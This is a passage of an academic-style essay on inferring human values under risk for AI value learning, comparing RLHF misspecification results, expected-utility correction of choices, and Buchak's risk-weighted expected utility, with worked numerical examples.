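*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that a single β can also produce the wrong ranking if people are more consistent on some questions than on others. If they are equally consistent on every question, their level of consistency only changes the scale of the inferred reward. In Xing's example, most people correctly prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, but they are ten times as sensitive to the difference between B and C as to the difference between A and C. A Bradley-Terry fit then ranks B first. Xing also found circular patterns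 in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. These patterns were too large to be sampling error, and no model that gives each chatbot a single score can reproduce them.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let β vary from one comparison to the next. A language model estimated how likely each preference was to reflect a cognitive bias, and the learner gave suspect preferences less influence. The researchers tested this on simulated feedback that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. Before training, the chatbot gave the correct answer 42% of the time. Training with β fixed at 1 reduced this to about 2%, and other fixed values did no better. Training with a separate β for each comparison raised it to 68%. When only half of the feedback favoured the biased answer, the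 chatbot with a fixed β was right 48% of the time, so a fixed β can cope with errors that balance out but not with errors that consistently favour the wrong answer.

The method's gains depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for those it could barely detect. The method also no longer treats departures as just noise. To apply it to the Allais choices, someone would first have to decide that those choices are biased.

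### How much harm a small mismatch can do

The example person is far from expected utility, but people who are closer to it do not necessarily cause proportionally smaller errors. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove this for the worst case in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all courses of action the same way. A Boltzmann learner can assume the wrong positive β without increasing this distance. But if it is even slightly wrong about the probabilities on which the person acts, or about the rate at which the person discounts the future, the distance can reach 0.5, which Skalse and Abate regard as very large.

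Suppose an action succeeds 80% of the time. Adding 1 point of reward for success and subtracting 4 for failure leaves its expected reward unchanged, and so does adding 1 million and subtracting 4 million. A learner that assumes an 80% chance of success can't tell these reward functions apart. But a person who acts as if the chance were 79% will avoid the action when these amounts are large, and the learner will wrongly infer that the action has a low expected reward. Probability weighting can create this kind of mismatch. For example, someone who gives an 80% chance of a single prize a weight of 0.61 acts as if the chance were 61%.

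Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too construct cases in which a tiny bias causes an enormous error, but only by altering the person's behaviour at exactly the points the learner observes. They then assume that the probability of each choice responds smoothly to the reward, a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once an increase in some reward has made an action less attractive, a further increase never makes it more attractive again. Under this assumption, the average squared error in the reward's parameters is at most a constant times the average mismatch between the assumed and actual behaviour, so a better model of people guarantees a tighter limit on the error. Their experiments, which included human players of a lunar landing game, fitted this pattern.

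Skalse and Abate object that the smoothness condition is hard to interpret, and that two reward functions with similar parameters can still rank actions in opposite ways. Their own result is limited because it relies on reward functions with large amounts that cancel out, and they accept that ruling such functions out in advance might avoid some of the worst cases. This cancellation can't arise when the learner estimates only the exponent of a utility function for money. In that case, a small distortion of a middling probability causes only a small error in the exponent. But standard estimates of probability weighting imply larger distortions, which moved the example person's inferred exponent from 0.88 to 0.39 even without such cancellation.

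## Second view: infer the person's utilities and correct the choices

A learner with a more realistic theory of choice can attribute some of the example person's caution to probability weighting instead of utility. On the second view, the learner then picks the option with the highest expected utility, using the person's utilities and the true probabilities instead of the weighted ones. Defenders of this view hold that probability weighting and loss aversion affect what people choose but are not part of what they want.

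The learner therefore needs one theory to interpret choices and another to make them. Prospect theory can describe people's choices more accurately even if expected utility is the better guide to how they should choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns choosing good means to one's ends. It also lists risk aversion among four major challenges to the theory.

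### Correcting a patient's answers

Economists first worked out the procedure for human advisers. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, proposed it for professionals who must decide for a client. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, illustrate it with a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments, but the answers contradict each other if we assume expected utility. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker offer their correction for cases like this, where an interviewer can't point out the contradictions and ask the patient to think again.

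The contradictions arise because different ways of asking produce different utilities. In the probability equivalence method, the interviewer fixes a sure outcome and asks what chance of success would make a gamble equally good. In the certainty equivalence method, the interviewer fixes the gamble and asks which sure outcome would match it. The two methods should agree under expected utility, but probability equivalence usually gives higher utilities. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2007) cites a study in which the utility of one health state ranged from 0.48 to 0.80, depending on the method. If death is 0 and full health is 1, an operation with a 65% chance of a full cure and a 35% chance of death would be worth having at 0.48 but not at 0.80.

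The correction attributes the gap to loss aversion and probability weighting. When the sure outcome is fixed, people seem to treat it as something they already have, so the gamble's bad outcome counts as a loss. When the gamble is fixed, they seem to start from its worst outcome, so everything else counts as a gain. If the best outcome has a utility of 1, the worst has 0, and p is the chance of the best, the utility of the sure outcome is

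w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λw⁻(1 − p)) for probability equivalence, and

w⁺(p) for certainty equivalence.

Here w⁺ and w⁻ are the weighting functions for gains and losses, and λ is the extra weight on losses, which Tversky and Kahneman estimated at 2.25. If λ is 1 and the weights equal the probabilities, both formulas reduce to p, as expected utility requires.

*The internal consistency of the standard gamble* (Oliver, 2003) reports a survey in which 30 people, mostly students, imagined choosing between ten more years in full health and a treatment that would either give them 40 years or kill them immediately. The median respondent wanted at least a 75% chance of success. Under expected utility, ten years would have a utility of 0.75. With the standard estimates, the first formula lowers this to 0.57 / (0.57 + 2.25 × 0.29), or about 0.46.

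Suppose an interviewer then asked the same person how many years of life for certain would be as good as a 58% chance of 40 years. The weight of a 58% chance is also about 0.46, so the theory predicts the answer would be ten years. An adviser who assumed expected utility would put the utility of ten years at 0.58. The correction replaces both 0.75 and 0.58 with 0.46.

### How well the correction works

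Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker found in their experiment that the correction removed the systematic discrepancies between the two methods. They based the correction on Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, which came from gambles on money, and did not tune it to their own participants.

Later tests were less favourable. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues measured the utilities of two health states with five methods, in sessions at least a week apart, with 65 economics students. Under expected utility, six to nine of the ten comparisons between methods showed a significant difference, depending on the health state and the number of years in it. After the standard correction, four to seven still did. With parameters fitted to the participants' own answers, only one to four did, but a model with more adjustable parameters will usually fit better. The standard correction also went too far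 in some cases, so that certainty equivalence now gave higher utilities than probability equivalence.

Oliver tested the two parts of the correction, loss aversion and probability weighting, separately. He made seven comparisons between a utility measured directly and the same utility measured through an intermediate outcome. Under expected utility, the two measurements differed significantly in three of the seven comparisons, and the full correction also left three. Correcting only for loss aversion left one, while correcting only for probability weighting, with the sure outcome still as the reference point, left five. Oliver suggests that weights estimated from gambles on money may not apply to years of life. The sample was small, but the result matters for the common ratio effect, because the usual description of that effect has no losses and the correction has to rely on probability weighting.

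Consistency is also a limited test, because a formula that gave every outcome a utility of 0.5 would be perfectly consistent but useless. *Testing the Predictive Validity of the Time Trade-Off and the Standard Gamble* therefore compared utilities with people's own rankings and choices. For decisions involving risk, the corrected utilities matched people's preferences better than the uncorrected ones. This is good evidence that the correction can improve a description of what people prefer, but it does not settle whether an adviser should overrule their risky choices.

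A learner that can choose its own questions may be able to avoid some of the distortion by asking people to compare one gamble with another, with no sure option. Two of the five methods in the 2007 experiment did this. Under expected utility, they gave similar utilities when the researchers assumed that every year of life was worth the same, but not when they allowed later years to be worth less. Leaving out the sure option therefore doesn't guarantee accurate utilities.

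### What a corrected adviser would do for the example person

The example person values an 80% chance of $4,000 at about $2,270. A corrected adviser keeps their exponent of 0.88 but replaces the weight of 0.61 with the true probability:

4,000 × 0.8^(1/0.88) ≈ $3,104

So the adviser takes the gamble, although the person would rather have the sure $3,000. In the other common ratio choice, the adviser and the person both prefer the 20% chance of $4,000 to the 25% chance of $3,000. The correction makes the two choices consistent by reversing the first.

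This advice depends on the exponent. The corrected value of the gamble exceeds $3,000 only if the exponent is above about 0.78. With a lower exponent, the adviser would approve of the sure $3,000 and overrule the person's second choice instead. The person's two choices don't show whether the exponent is above or below 0.78, because with the standard weights they fit any exponent from about 0.4 to 1.7.

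Many more choices of the same kind may not settle it either, because gambles with only one prize above zero cannot separate utility from weighting. For example, an exponent of 0.70 and a weight of 0.67 for an 80% chance would again give a certainty equivalent of $2,270. But the corrected value would be about $2,910, and the adviser would take the sure $3,000. Two learners could therefore predict all of these choices equally well but give opposite advice.

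### The argument from choices in sequence

Even with the right exponent, the adviser needs a reason to think the person is wrong to violate expected utility. One well-known argument turns the common ratio problem into a two-stage decision.

The person first enters a draw, which they have a 25% chance of passing. If they fail, they get nothing. If they pass, they choose between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000. Before the draw, a plan to take the $3,000 amounts to a 25% chance of $3,000, and a plan to gamble amounts to a 20% chance of $4,000. The example person prefers the plan to gamble. But if they pass the draw, they now prefer the sure $3,000 and abandon that plan.

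A trader could profit from this. Suppose the person starts with a ticket that pays $3,000 if they pass the draw. The trader offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives them an 80% chance of $4,000 if they pass. The person prefers the new ticket and accepts. If they pass, the trader offers to buy the new ticket back for $2,500. The person now values it at $2,270, so they sell. They have gone from a 25% chance of $3,000 to a 25% chance of $2,500. The trader collects $3,000 on the original ticket, pays $2,500, and takes no risk as long as the person's preferences are predictable.

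The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky told a version of this story in a 2008 blog post, *The Allais Paradox*. A switch determines whether someone who wins a die roll will receive $24,000 or a 33-in-34 chance of $27,000. The person pays a penny to set the switch to the gamble before the roll, and another penny to set it back afterwards. Philosophers call such a scheme a money pump. The argument works even with small sums, because the person still pays to end up where they could have stayed for free.

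But someone with the common ratio preferences doesn't have to behave this way. The trader succeeds only if the person judges the two-stage plans by their overall probabilities, fails to foresee the second trade, and chooses after the draw as if it had never happened.

Many people do not meet the first condition. In their 1979 paper, Kahneman and Tversky described a two-stage game like this one and asked people to choose before the draw. 78% chose the sure $3,000, apparently because they ignored the stage that both options shared. They would refuse the trader's first offer. But people usually prefer the 20% chance of $4,000 when they see the same overall probabilities in a single stage, so their answers depend on the description of the gamble. An advocate of correction will consider that another mistake.

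Others may see the second trade coming. A sophisticated chooser, as this debate calls them, predicts their own later choices and considers only plans that they will carry out. The example person would then realise that they will sell the new ticket for $2,500, and would keep the old one. This protects them from the trader but leaves them with a 25% chance of $3,000 when they would rather have had a 20% chance of $4,000. They would even accept a cut of up to about $600 in the $4,000 prize to be bound to the gamble, so that they could not change their mind. An expected utility maximiser has no reason to pay for such a restriction, because they expect to agree with their plan when the time comes.

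The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a third way of choosing, resolute choice. A resolute person adopts the plan they like best and sticks to it. They exchange the first ticket, pass the draw, refuse the $2,500 and take the 80% chance of $4,000. The trader makes no profit and the person gets the gamble they originally wanted. The difficulty is explaining why they should refuse. After the draw, they face the same possible outcomes as someone simply offered a choice between a sure $3,000 and the gamble, and in that situation they would take the $3,000.

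In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice Under Uncertainty* (1989), the economist Mark Machina explained that the money-pump argument assumes the 75% chance of getting nothing no longer matters once the draw is over. This assumption is close to the independence axiom itself, because both plans share the chance of failing the draw. Someone who rejects the axiom can also reject the assumption and let the risk they have already run affect their later choice. If so, the argument assumes much of what it was meant to prove.

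Machina illustrates this with a mother who has one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright. When one child wins, the other could ask her to toss again, arguing that she still prefers a toss to handing over the treat. She can reasonably refuse, because the loser has already had a fair chance.

The example shows that past risks can matter, but the mother has an obvious reason to count them, which is fairness. It is harder to say why someone who has passed a draw for money should care about the chance they had of failing it. A learner would also have to know which of the many risks a person has lived through still affect their preferences.

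The argument therefore gives an adviser a good reason to intervene when someone is about to make both trades. It gives much less reason to overrule a single choice of the sure $3,000, with no earlier plan and no trader. Philosophers such as Lara Buchak, who defends giving extra weight to bad outcomes as rational, can accept that people should avoid being exploited without accepting expected utility. Infante and colleagues note that a person who never exchanges anything is also safe from money pumps, though no consistent set of preferences would explain their behaviour. The argument also does not show which preference to change, because taking the $3,000 option both times would defeat the trader as surely as taking the $4,000 option both times.

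### The inner rational agent

Even if people ought to maximise expected utility, they may not already have preferences that fit the theory and that a learner could uncover. Infante and colleagues argue that the correction depends on picturing the person as an inner rational agent inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, the shell distorts them, and the economist tries to recover them. But nobody has observed the inner agent's preferences, and a psychological account of how people choose does not require them.

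They compare the Allais choices with an experiment on coffee mugs. Students who had been given a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. It is hard to think of a good reason for the difference, but that doesn't make either figure the correct value. Similarly, the usual pair of Allais choices violates expected utility, but the theory doesn't identify which choice is wrong. When the statistician Leonard Savage reconsidered his own choices, he kept the sure prize and changed the other choice. The correction would instead overrule his choice of the sure prize, unless the larger prize was worth less than 1.1 times as much to him.

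One answer is that probability weighting is itself an error, because a 1% chance should not count as 9%. Infante and colleagues reply that people who make the Allais choices have no false belief about the probabilities. If you asked them how likely an outcome with a stated 1% probability was, they would say 1%. They would have made an error if they had tried to calculate expected utility with the wrong numbers, but few people choose between gambles that way, and the 9% weight is part of an economist's description of the choice.

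We could instead define a person's true preferences as those they would have if they reasoned perfectly, but perfect reasoning may not settle every preference. Infante and colleagues imagine a man called Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is at the front of the counter. With unlimited information, attention, intelligence and self-control, Joe would know exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and what it would do to his health. But those facts may not determine how much weight he should give enjoyment relative to health. If they don't, he makes no mistake in following his inclination, which still depends on the display. The example person may likewise understand the gamble perfectly and still have no settled view about how much certainty is worth.

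The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose work on preferences Infante and colleagues had also criticised, disputes the objection in *On the Econ within* (2016). He questions their claims that purified preferences have no psychological basis and that there is little evidence about them. As his critics report it, Hausman holds that we can learn what matters most to Joe without imagining an agent inside him. If Joe cares about his health in general and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, that is evidence that health matters more to him than sweets. Researchers could also observe his choices in settings that present the options without bias.

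Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) doubt in their reply, *'On the Econ within'*, that anyone can identify an unbiased setting. For some pairs of options, people choose one but put a higher price on the other when they value each separately, and neither way of asking is obviously biased. Regret doesn't identify an unbiased setting either. Joe may regret the cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he had been unable to buy it when he was hungry, he might have regretted going without it. Hausman's defence is also of limited use to a corrected adviser, because he rejects the method of Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker as "question-begging" and relies on evidence about a person's aims that a record of choices between gambles would not contain.

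The objection allows some corrections. Infante and colleagues accept that people who fail to find the cheapest of several tariffs for identical energy have probably made a mistake, because prices rank the tariffs independently of anyone's judgement. The trader's victim is in a similar position, because a 25% chance of $2,500 is worse than a 25% chance of $3,000 for anyone who wants more money. A learner could therefore warn against the trades without assuming expected utility. But no such ranking exists between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000.

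Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker also offer a more modest defence. In a passage that Infante and colleagues quote, they concede that the existence of true underlying preferences is controversial, but call their assumptions the best they can think of when someone has to decide on the basis of "quick and dirty data". Infante and colleagues do not object to the method on those terms, which they call regularisation. They compare it to an economic model of unemployment in which every worker has one home. Some real people have two homes or none, so the economist assigns them one to make the model work, without claiming that they really live there. A doctor could likewise adjust a patient's answers to fit expected utility in order to have a consistent basis for the decision. For the example person, $3,104 would then be a figure the adviser constructs in order to choose, and the case for using it instead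 of $2,270 would depend on the adviser's own standard for good decisions.

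## Third view: respect the person's attitude to risk

The corrected adviser uses expected utility as its standard for a good decision, so it takes the 80% chance of $4,000 for someone who would rather have the sure $3,000. On the third view, it should use the person's own standard. People differ in how much they will give up in the best case to improve the worst case. Defenders of this view hold that this trade-off is part of what someone wants, just as their liking for money is, and that a learner should preserve it.

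The philosopher Lara Buchak defended the view in detail in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. She accepts, as Ahmed notes in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, that maximising expected utility is enough to make someone's choices rational, but she denies that it is necessary.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak's formula builds up a gamble's value from its worst outcome. With two outcomes, expected utility is the utility of the worse one plus p times the improvement, where p is the chance of the better one. Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, replaces that p with r(p), where r is the person's risk function. The result is the gamble's risk-weighted expected utility (REU):

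REU = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

The risk function starts at r(0) = 0, ends at r(1) = 1 and never falls in between. Suppose someone values every dollar equally and has r(p) = p². A coin flip for $100 or nothing is then worth 0.25 × $100, or $25, to them, although it pays $50 on average. A person with this risk function values a gamble at the average of the worse result from two independent plays. For the coin flip, the worse result is $100 only if both flips win, which happens a quarter of the time.

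With more outcomes, list them from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ, and let Pᵢ be the chance of getting xᵢ or something better. Then

REU(L) = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

In *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, Buchak (2017) applies this to someone choosing between a risky start-up and a dull but stable job. The job has a utility of 4. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of spectacular success (7).

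| Improvement in utility | Chance of getting it | Weight if r(p) = p² | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| From 1 to 4 | 80% | 0.64 | 1.92 |
| From 4 to 6 | 30% | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| From 6 to 7 | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The start-up's expected utility is 4.01, so an expected utility maximiser narrowly prefers it. With r(p) = p², the person values it at only 3.10 and takes the job. Someone with r(p) = √p, who gives extra weight to the better outcomes, values it at 4.88.

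Algebraically, this is rank-dependent utility. Each utility between the worst and the best appears twice in the formula, once added with the weight r(Pᵢ) and once subtracted with the weight r(Pᵢ₊₁). Collecting the terms gives each outcome a weight of r(Pᵢ) − r(Pᵢ₊₁), which is the decision weight from Quiggin's theory with r in place of w. In the example, failure gets a weight of 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, although its probability is 0.2. Quiggin took the probabilities as given, but Buchak adds a separate place for beliefs by applying r to the person's own estimates of how likely things are. Two people can therefore hold the same beliefs and still differ in their attitude to risk.

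### An attitude instead of a misperception

Even if w and r are the same function, what an AI should do with it depends on which interpretation is right. If the example person's weight of 0.61 is a distorted view of an 80% chance, an AI acting for them should use 80% instead. If the weight is their considered attitude to risk, the AI should keep it and make both common ratio choices as the person would, taking the sure $3,000 in the first and the 20% chance of $4,000 in the second.

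Buchak describes the risk function as a measure of how someone pursues the things they want when they can't be sure of getting all of them. On this view, it is neither a belief about how likely things are to go badly nor a desire for safety that could go into the utility function. This fits the observation by Infante and colleagues that people who make the Allais choices can state the probabilities correctly.

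Respecting the attitude also requires inferring less from the data than correcting it does. In the previous section, two learners fitted the same single-prize choices but gave opposite advice after correction. If they keep their weights, both take the $3,000, though they could still disagree about gambles with several prizes.

The example person is an awkward case for Buchak's interpretation, however. Her main examples have convex risk functions, such as p², which give every improvement less weight than its probability. With r(p) = p², someone makes both Allais choices if $5 million is worth between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much to them as $1 million. But p² can't produce the common ratio effect. It gives an 80% chance 0.64 times the weight of certainty and a 20% chance 0.64 times the weight of a 25% chance, so the person's preference never reverses. Some other convex functions allow the reversal.

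The standard inverted-S weighting function is not convex, and it leads the example person to overvalue long shots. Buchak's formula permits this shape because it requires only that r never decrease, but concern for the worst case does not explain it. A defender would have to add that the person also cares especially about the best case. An AI that respected the whole curve would then pay up to $399 on their behalf for a 5% chance of $4,000.

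On Buchak's account, the weight of an outcome depends on its rank, meaning how good it is compared with the gamble's other possible outcomes. Bernheim and Sprenger found that changing an outcome's rank hardly changed its weight. If their result holds outside the laboratory, much of the probability weighting economists have measured is not the attitude Buchak defends, even though the two are numerically the same for gambles with a single prize.

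### Why the worst case could matter

Buchak describes two people who, for different reasons, prefer $50 to a coin flip for $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of $50 than risk getting nothing. Under expected utility theory, both must have a concave utility function. That is a fair description of Alice, but it wrongly attributes Bob's caution to how he values money rather than to how he views gambles.

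Buchak then argues that Bob is reasoning well. Someone choosing the means to their ends has to decide how much they want each outcome and judge how likely each option is to produce it. When one option guarantees something fairly good and another offers a chance of something much better, they also have to decide how far to risk the worse for the sake of the better. Under expected utility theory, everyone has to make this decision the same way, by considering only the average utility of each option. Buchak replies that rationality does not require people to want particular things, and she sees no reason why it should require a single way of pursuing what they want.

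Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two coin flips that differ greatly in risk but both have an expected utility of 4.5. One wins 10 units of utility or loses 1, and the other wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. An expected utility maximiser is indifferent between them, but with the risk function r(p) = p², the small bet is worth 1.75 and the large one about −500,000.

A defender of expected utility can answer, as in the case of Nate and Kate, that a person who turns down the large bet has reported their utilities wrongly. The two sides disagree about whether a possible loss can count against an option by more than its badness times its probability. Buchak thinks it can, because how bad an option could turn out to be is a feature of the whole option, not of any single outcome.

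The Allais choices then follow from one consistent attitude to risk. When both options could leave the person with nothing, their minimums are equal, so the person chooses the one with the larger prize. When one option guarantees $1 million, its minimum is far higher, and that can outweigh the chance of $5 million. Buchak's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the risk function to a rule for sharing benefits among a person's possible future selves. Giving extra weight to the selves that do worst is like giving priority to the worst-off members of a society. The comparison helps explain the attitude, but only one of these selves will exist, so nobody is treated unfairly if the others do badly.

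### Could richer outcomes do the same work?

Some philosophers accept that the Allais choices are reasonable but deny that they violate expected utility. As the first section explained, they count getting nothing after turning down a sure million as a worse outcome than getting nothing otherwise. Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson have developed this idea systematically. In one version of their proposal, people can care about what would have happened if they had chosen differently. In another, people can care about the chances themselves, so a 50% chance of $100 need not be half as desirable as $100. If such an account works, we don't need a separate risk function.

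The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two worries about this strategy. The first is that it makes the theory trivial, because almost any choice then fits. For example, we can use expected utility to reproduce the choice of the person who values a coin flip for $100 at $25 by saying that getting nothing from this flip is as bad for them as losing $50, because half of 100 minus half of 50 is 25.

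The other worry is that the strategy requires preferences over impossible gambles. Expected utility theory derives utilities from preferences over gambles that combine outcomes freely. If one outcome is "$1 million, with the comfort of having been certain of it", then some gamble must offer a 10% chance of that outcome. Nobody could face such a gamble, so it is hard to know what preferring it would mean.

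The objection is less of a threat to a value learner than to Buchak, because any real regret the person would suffer is also a reason to take the sure $3,000. The two accounts give different recommendations when the person would feel no regret. For example, an AI might manage someone's savings and report only the final balance. The person will never learn which gambles the AI took or turned down, so regret gives it no reason to avoid them. But if the person is like Bob, the sure amount is still better for them.

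Buchak's theory has its own difficulty with how outcomes are described. A million dollars is not really a final outcome, because how much good it does depends on how the rest of the person's life goes. When fully described, a "sure" million is therefore also a gamble. *Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg 2017) shows that on one natural way of describing the Allais options as gambles of this kind, Buchak's model is risk-seeking instead of risk-averse. A learner that uses her formula may reach different conclusions depending on how much detail it includes in its descriptions of outcomes.

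### The long run

The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (Thoma 2019) shows that Buchak's theory can account for both answers. For someone who values every dollar equally and has r(p) = p², a single bet is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300, or −$25. Two bets are worth −$12.50 in total, three are worth about $9, and a hundred are worth more than $4,000. The hundred bets pay $5,000 on average and lose money less than 0.5% of the time. An expected utility maximiser who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to must also refuse the series.

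But most people face favourable small gambles one at a time, throughout their lives. Someone who judges each of Samuelson's bets separately refuses all hundred and almost certainly ends up poorer than if they had accepted them. An AI could do the same on a larger scale. Suppose it faces the example person's choice between $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000 a thousand times, with independent results, and takes the $3,000 each time. The person ends up with $3 million. The gambles would have paid $3.2 million on average, with less than a one in 10,000 chance of paying under $3 million. The person's own weights would favour the gambles if they came as a single package. By respecting each preference separately, the AI gives up $200,000 on average.

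The person can avoid this by choosing a plan for the whole series and sticking to it. Many critics of expected utility already rely on this kind of resolute choice as a defence against money pumps. But as the number of repetitions grows, the risk-weighted value of each bet approaches its expected utility. Thoma concludes that a resolute follower of Buchak's theory who takes account of all the choices in their life will treat small gambles much as an expected utility maximiser would. On these assumptions, the theory doesn't justify ordinary caution about small gambles, which it was meant to do.

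Letting people decide how many choices to consider together causes a different problem. In one of Thoma's examples, a commuter can cycle, which always takes the same time, or catch a train that might be late or might leave time for a coffee. If the utilities match those in Samuelson's bet, a commuter with r(p) = p² cycles when they plan two journeys together and takes the train when they plan three. The same risk function can then lead to bold or cautious behaviour, so it no longer describes a steady trait that a learner could discover and preserve.

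Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, replies that the two theories still disagree in many cases that matter. They can disagree when the stakes are especially high, when someone is near the end of their life and has few choices left, for some risk attitudes, and when two options have the same expected value. Wilkinson's example of the last case is a choice between a sure benefit of 1 and a coin flip for 2 or nothing, where repetition never gives the flip a higher average. Wilkinson adds that the argument relies on resolute choice, which is controversial, and that a similar argument applies to people who are risk-averse within expected utility theory.

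The long run can also be very long. Someone with r(p) = p² who chooses repeatedly between a sure $1,000 and a 1% chance of $110,000 would prefer the gambles only if there were about 3,800 or more of them. Few people face that many choices of this kind.

Thoma's argument is therefore strongest for the frequent, small and independent decisions that people might well hand over to an AI. An AI can follow a policy for these decisions more easily than a person can, and applying the person's attitude to risk to their combined outcome gives the person more of what they want than applying it to each choice. A decision about whether to have an operation or change career is not part of a long series whose outcomes average out, so the person's attitude to risk makes as much difference as Buchak supposes.

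Another drawback, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people who reject independence may turn down free information. In the two-stage draw, the example person would rather choose without hearing the result, because hearing it first would lead them to abandon the gamble they had planned. An AI that copied this attitude one choice at a time might decline to look at useful evidence, but an AI that could stick to its plan would not need to.

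### Expected utility as a standard for AI

The arguments from repetition leave expected utility with considerable authority, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether AI designers should grant it that authority at all. Many designers have assumed that a sufficiently capable AI must act as if it maximises expected utility, because otherwise others could exploit it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a rational agent need not be able to rank every pair of options. An agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid exploitation by never accepting an option it likes less than one it has already turned down.

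Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that such gaps in people's preferences are worth preserving. Someone deciding whether to emigrate may be unable to say how much material security would make up for a loss of political freedom. An AI that assigned a single utility to each option would steer them towards one option, although they had formed no preference. The researchers add that, for a large class of utility functions, choosing in line with the axioms of expected utility theory takes an impractical amount of computation. They also point out that almost any behaviour maximises some utility function, so knowing that an AI maximises one reveals little about what it will do. They would prefer many AI systems to be like tools, with coherent preferences only within a limited task.

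These arguments don't directly support keeping someone's risk weighting, because they rest on incomplete preferences, computation and lack of content rather than attitudes to risk. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues even list misjudging high and low probabilities among systematic departures from optimal choice. Their main complaint also applies to Buchak's theory, which gives every gamble a number and so ranks every pair of options. But their arguments do weaken the presumption that an AI must correct a choice merely because it violates one of the axioms.

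### Which departures to respect

Accepting Buchak's argument doesn't mean that a value learner has to preserve every choice people make. Her theory, like other rank-dependent theories, never ranks a dominated option above the one that dominates it. It therefore doesn't support someone who prefers more money to less but picks a ticket with prizes of $100 and $99 over one with the same overall chance of winning and only $100 prizes.

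Choices that depend on whether the options are described as gains or losses are also poor candidates for respect. Suppose someone receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for sure and a coin flip for another $1,000. Tversky and Kahneman's estimates imply that they take the $500. If they instead receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for sure and a coin flip that loses $1,000 or nothing, the same estimates imply that they take the coin flip. In both cases, the options are $1,500 for sure and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. An AI that respected both choices would need to know how the offer was worded before it could decide what the person wanted.

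A learner could therefore keep the utility function and the rank-dependent weights and discard the movable reference point, perhaps without losing much accuracy. *The empirical adequacy of cumulative prospect theory and its implications* (Harrison and Ross, 2017) reviewed earlier studies and new experimental data and found that different theories fit different people. Where expected utility failed, rank-dependent utility described more of the choices than cumulative prospect theory did. Most of the apparent loss aversion came from probability weighting rather than a special dislike of losses. Some people mind giving up things they have come to rely on, but a learner can include that in the utility of the outcome, where it does not change with how the choice is worded.

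### Measuring welfare with people's own risk preferences

Economists face much the same problem when they judge whether a financial product has made its buyers better off. In *Varieties of Paternalism and the Heterogeneity of Utility Structures*, Harrison and Ross estimate a person's risk preferences from a run of other choices and count a purchase as a mistake if it conflicts with those preferences. They reject both the idea that every purchase must have benefited the buyer because the buyer chose it and the use of a standard imposed from outside. In a project for a South African seller of investments, they used people's choices between lotteries in a laboratory to assess the same people's choices between funds.

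Suppose an insurance policy costs $80 and covers a 5% chance of losing $1,000. For someone who values every dollar equally and maximises expected utility, the cover is worth $50, so buying it leaves them $30 worse off. A second person also values every dollar equally but weights probabilities by rank, using the standard weighting function. The 95% chance of no loss gets a weight of 0.79, which leaves 0.21 for the loss, so the cover is worth about $207 to them. On this view, they gain $127 by buying the policy and would be making a mistake if they turned it down. An adviser who applied expected utility to everyone would tell both people not to buy.

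The method depends on good estimates of each person's risk preferences. Gao, Harrison and Tchernis (2021), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics and Risk Preferences*, start with a prior estimate and update it with the person's choices, much as a value learner does. In their study of insurance purchases, this changed their evaluation of people's decisions. Harrison and Ross acknowledge that the approach also assumes risk preferences are somewhat stable across settings.

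Harrison and Ross arrive at a practice close to Buchak's for different reasons. They treat a preference as something an observer ascribes to a person to make sense of a pattern in their behaviour, not as an inner state the person has reflected on. This allows them to recognise an isolated slip, because it breaks the pattern. But an error that someone makes every time is part of the pattern, so a person who has always misunderstood small probabilities will appear to have an unusual attitude to risk.

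## Fourth view: model values and distortions separately, and leave open which to act on

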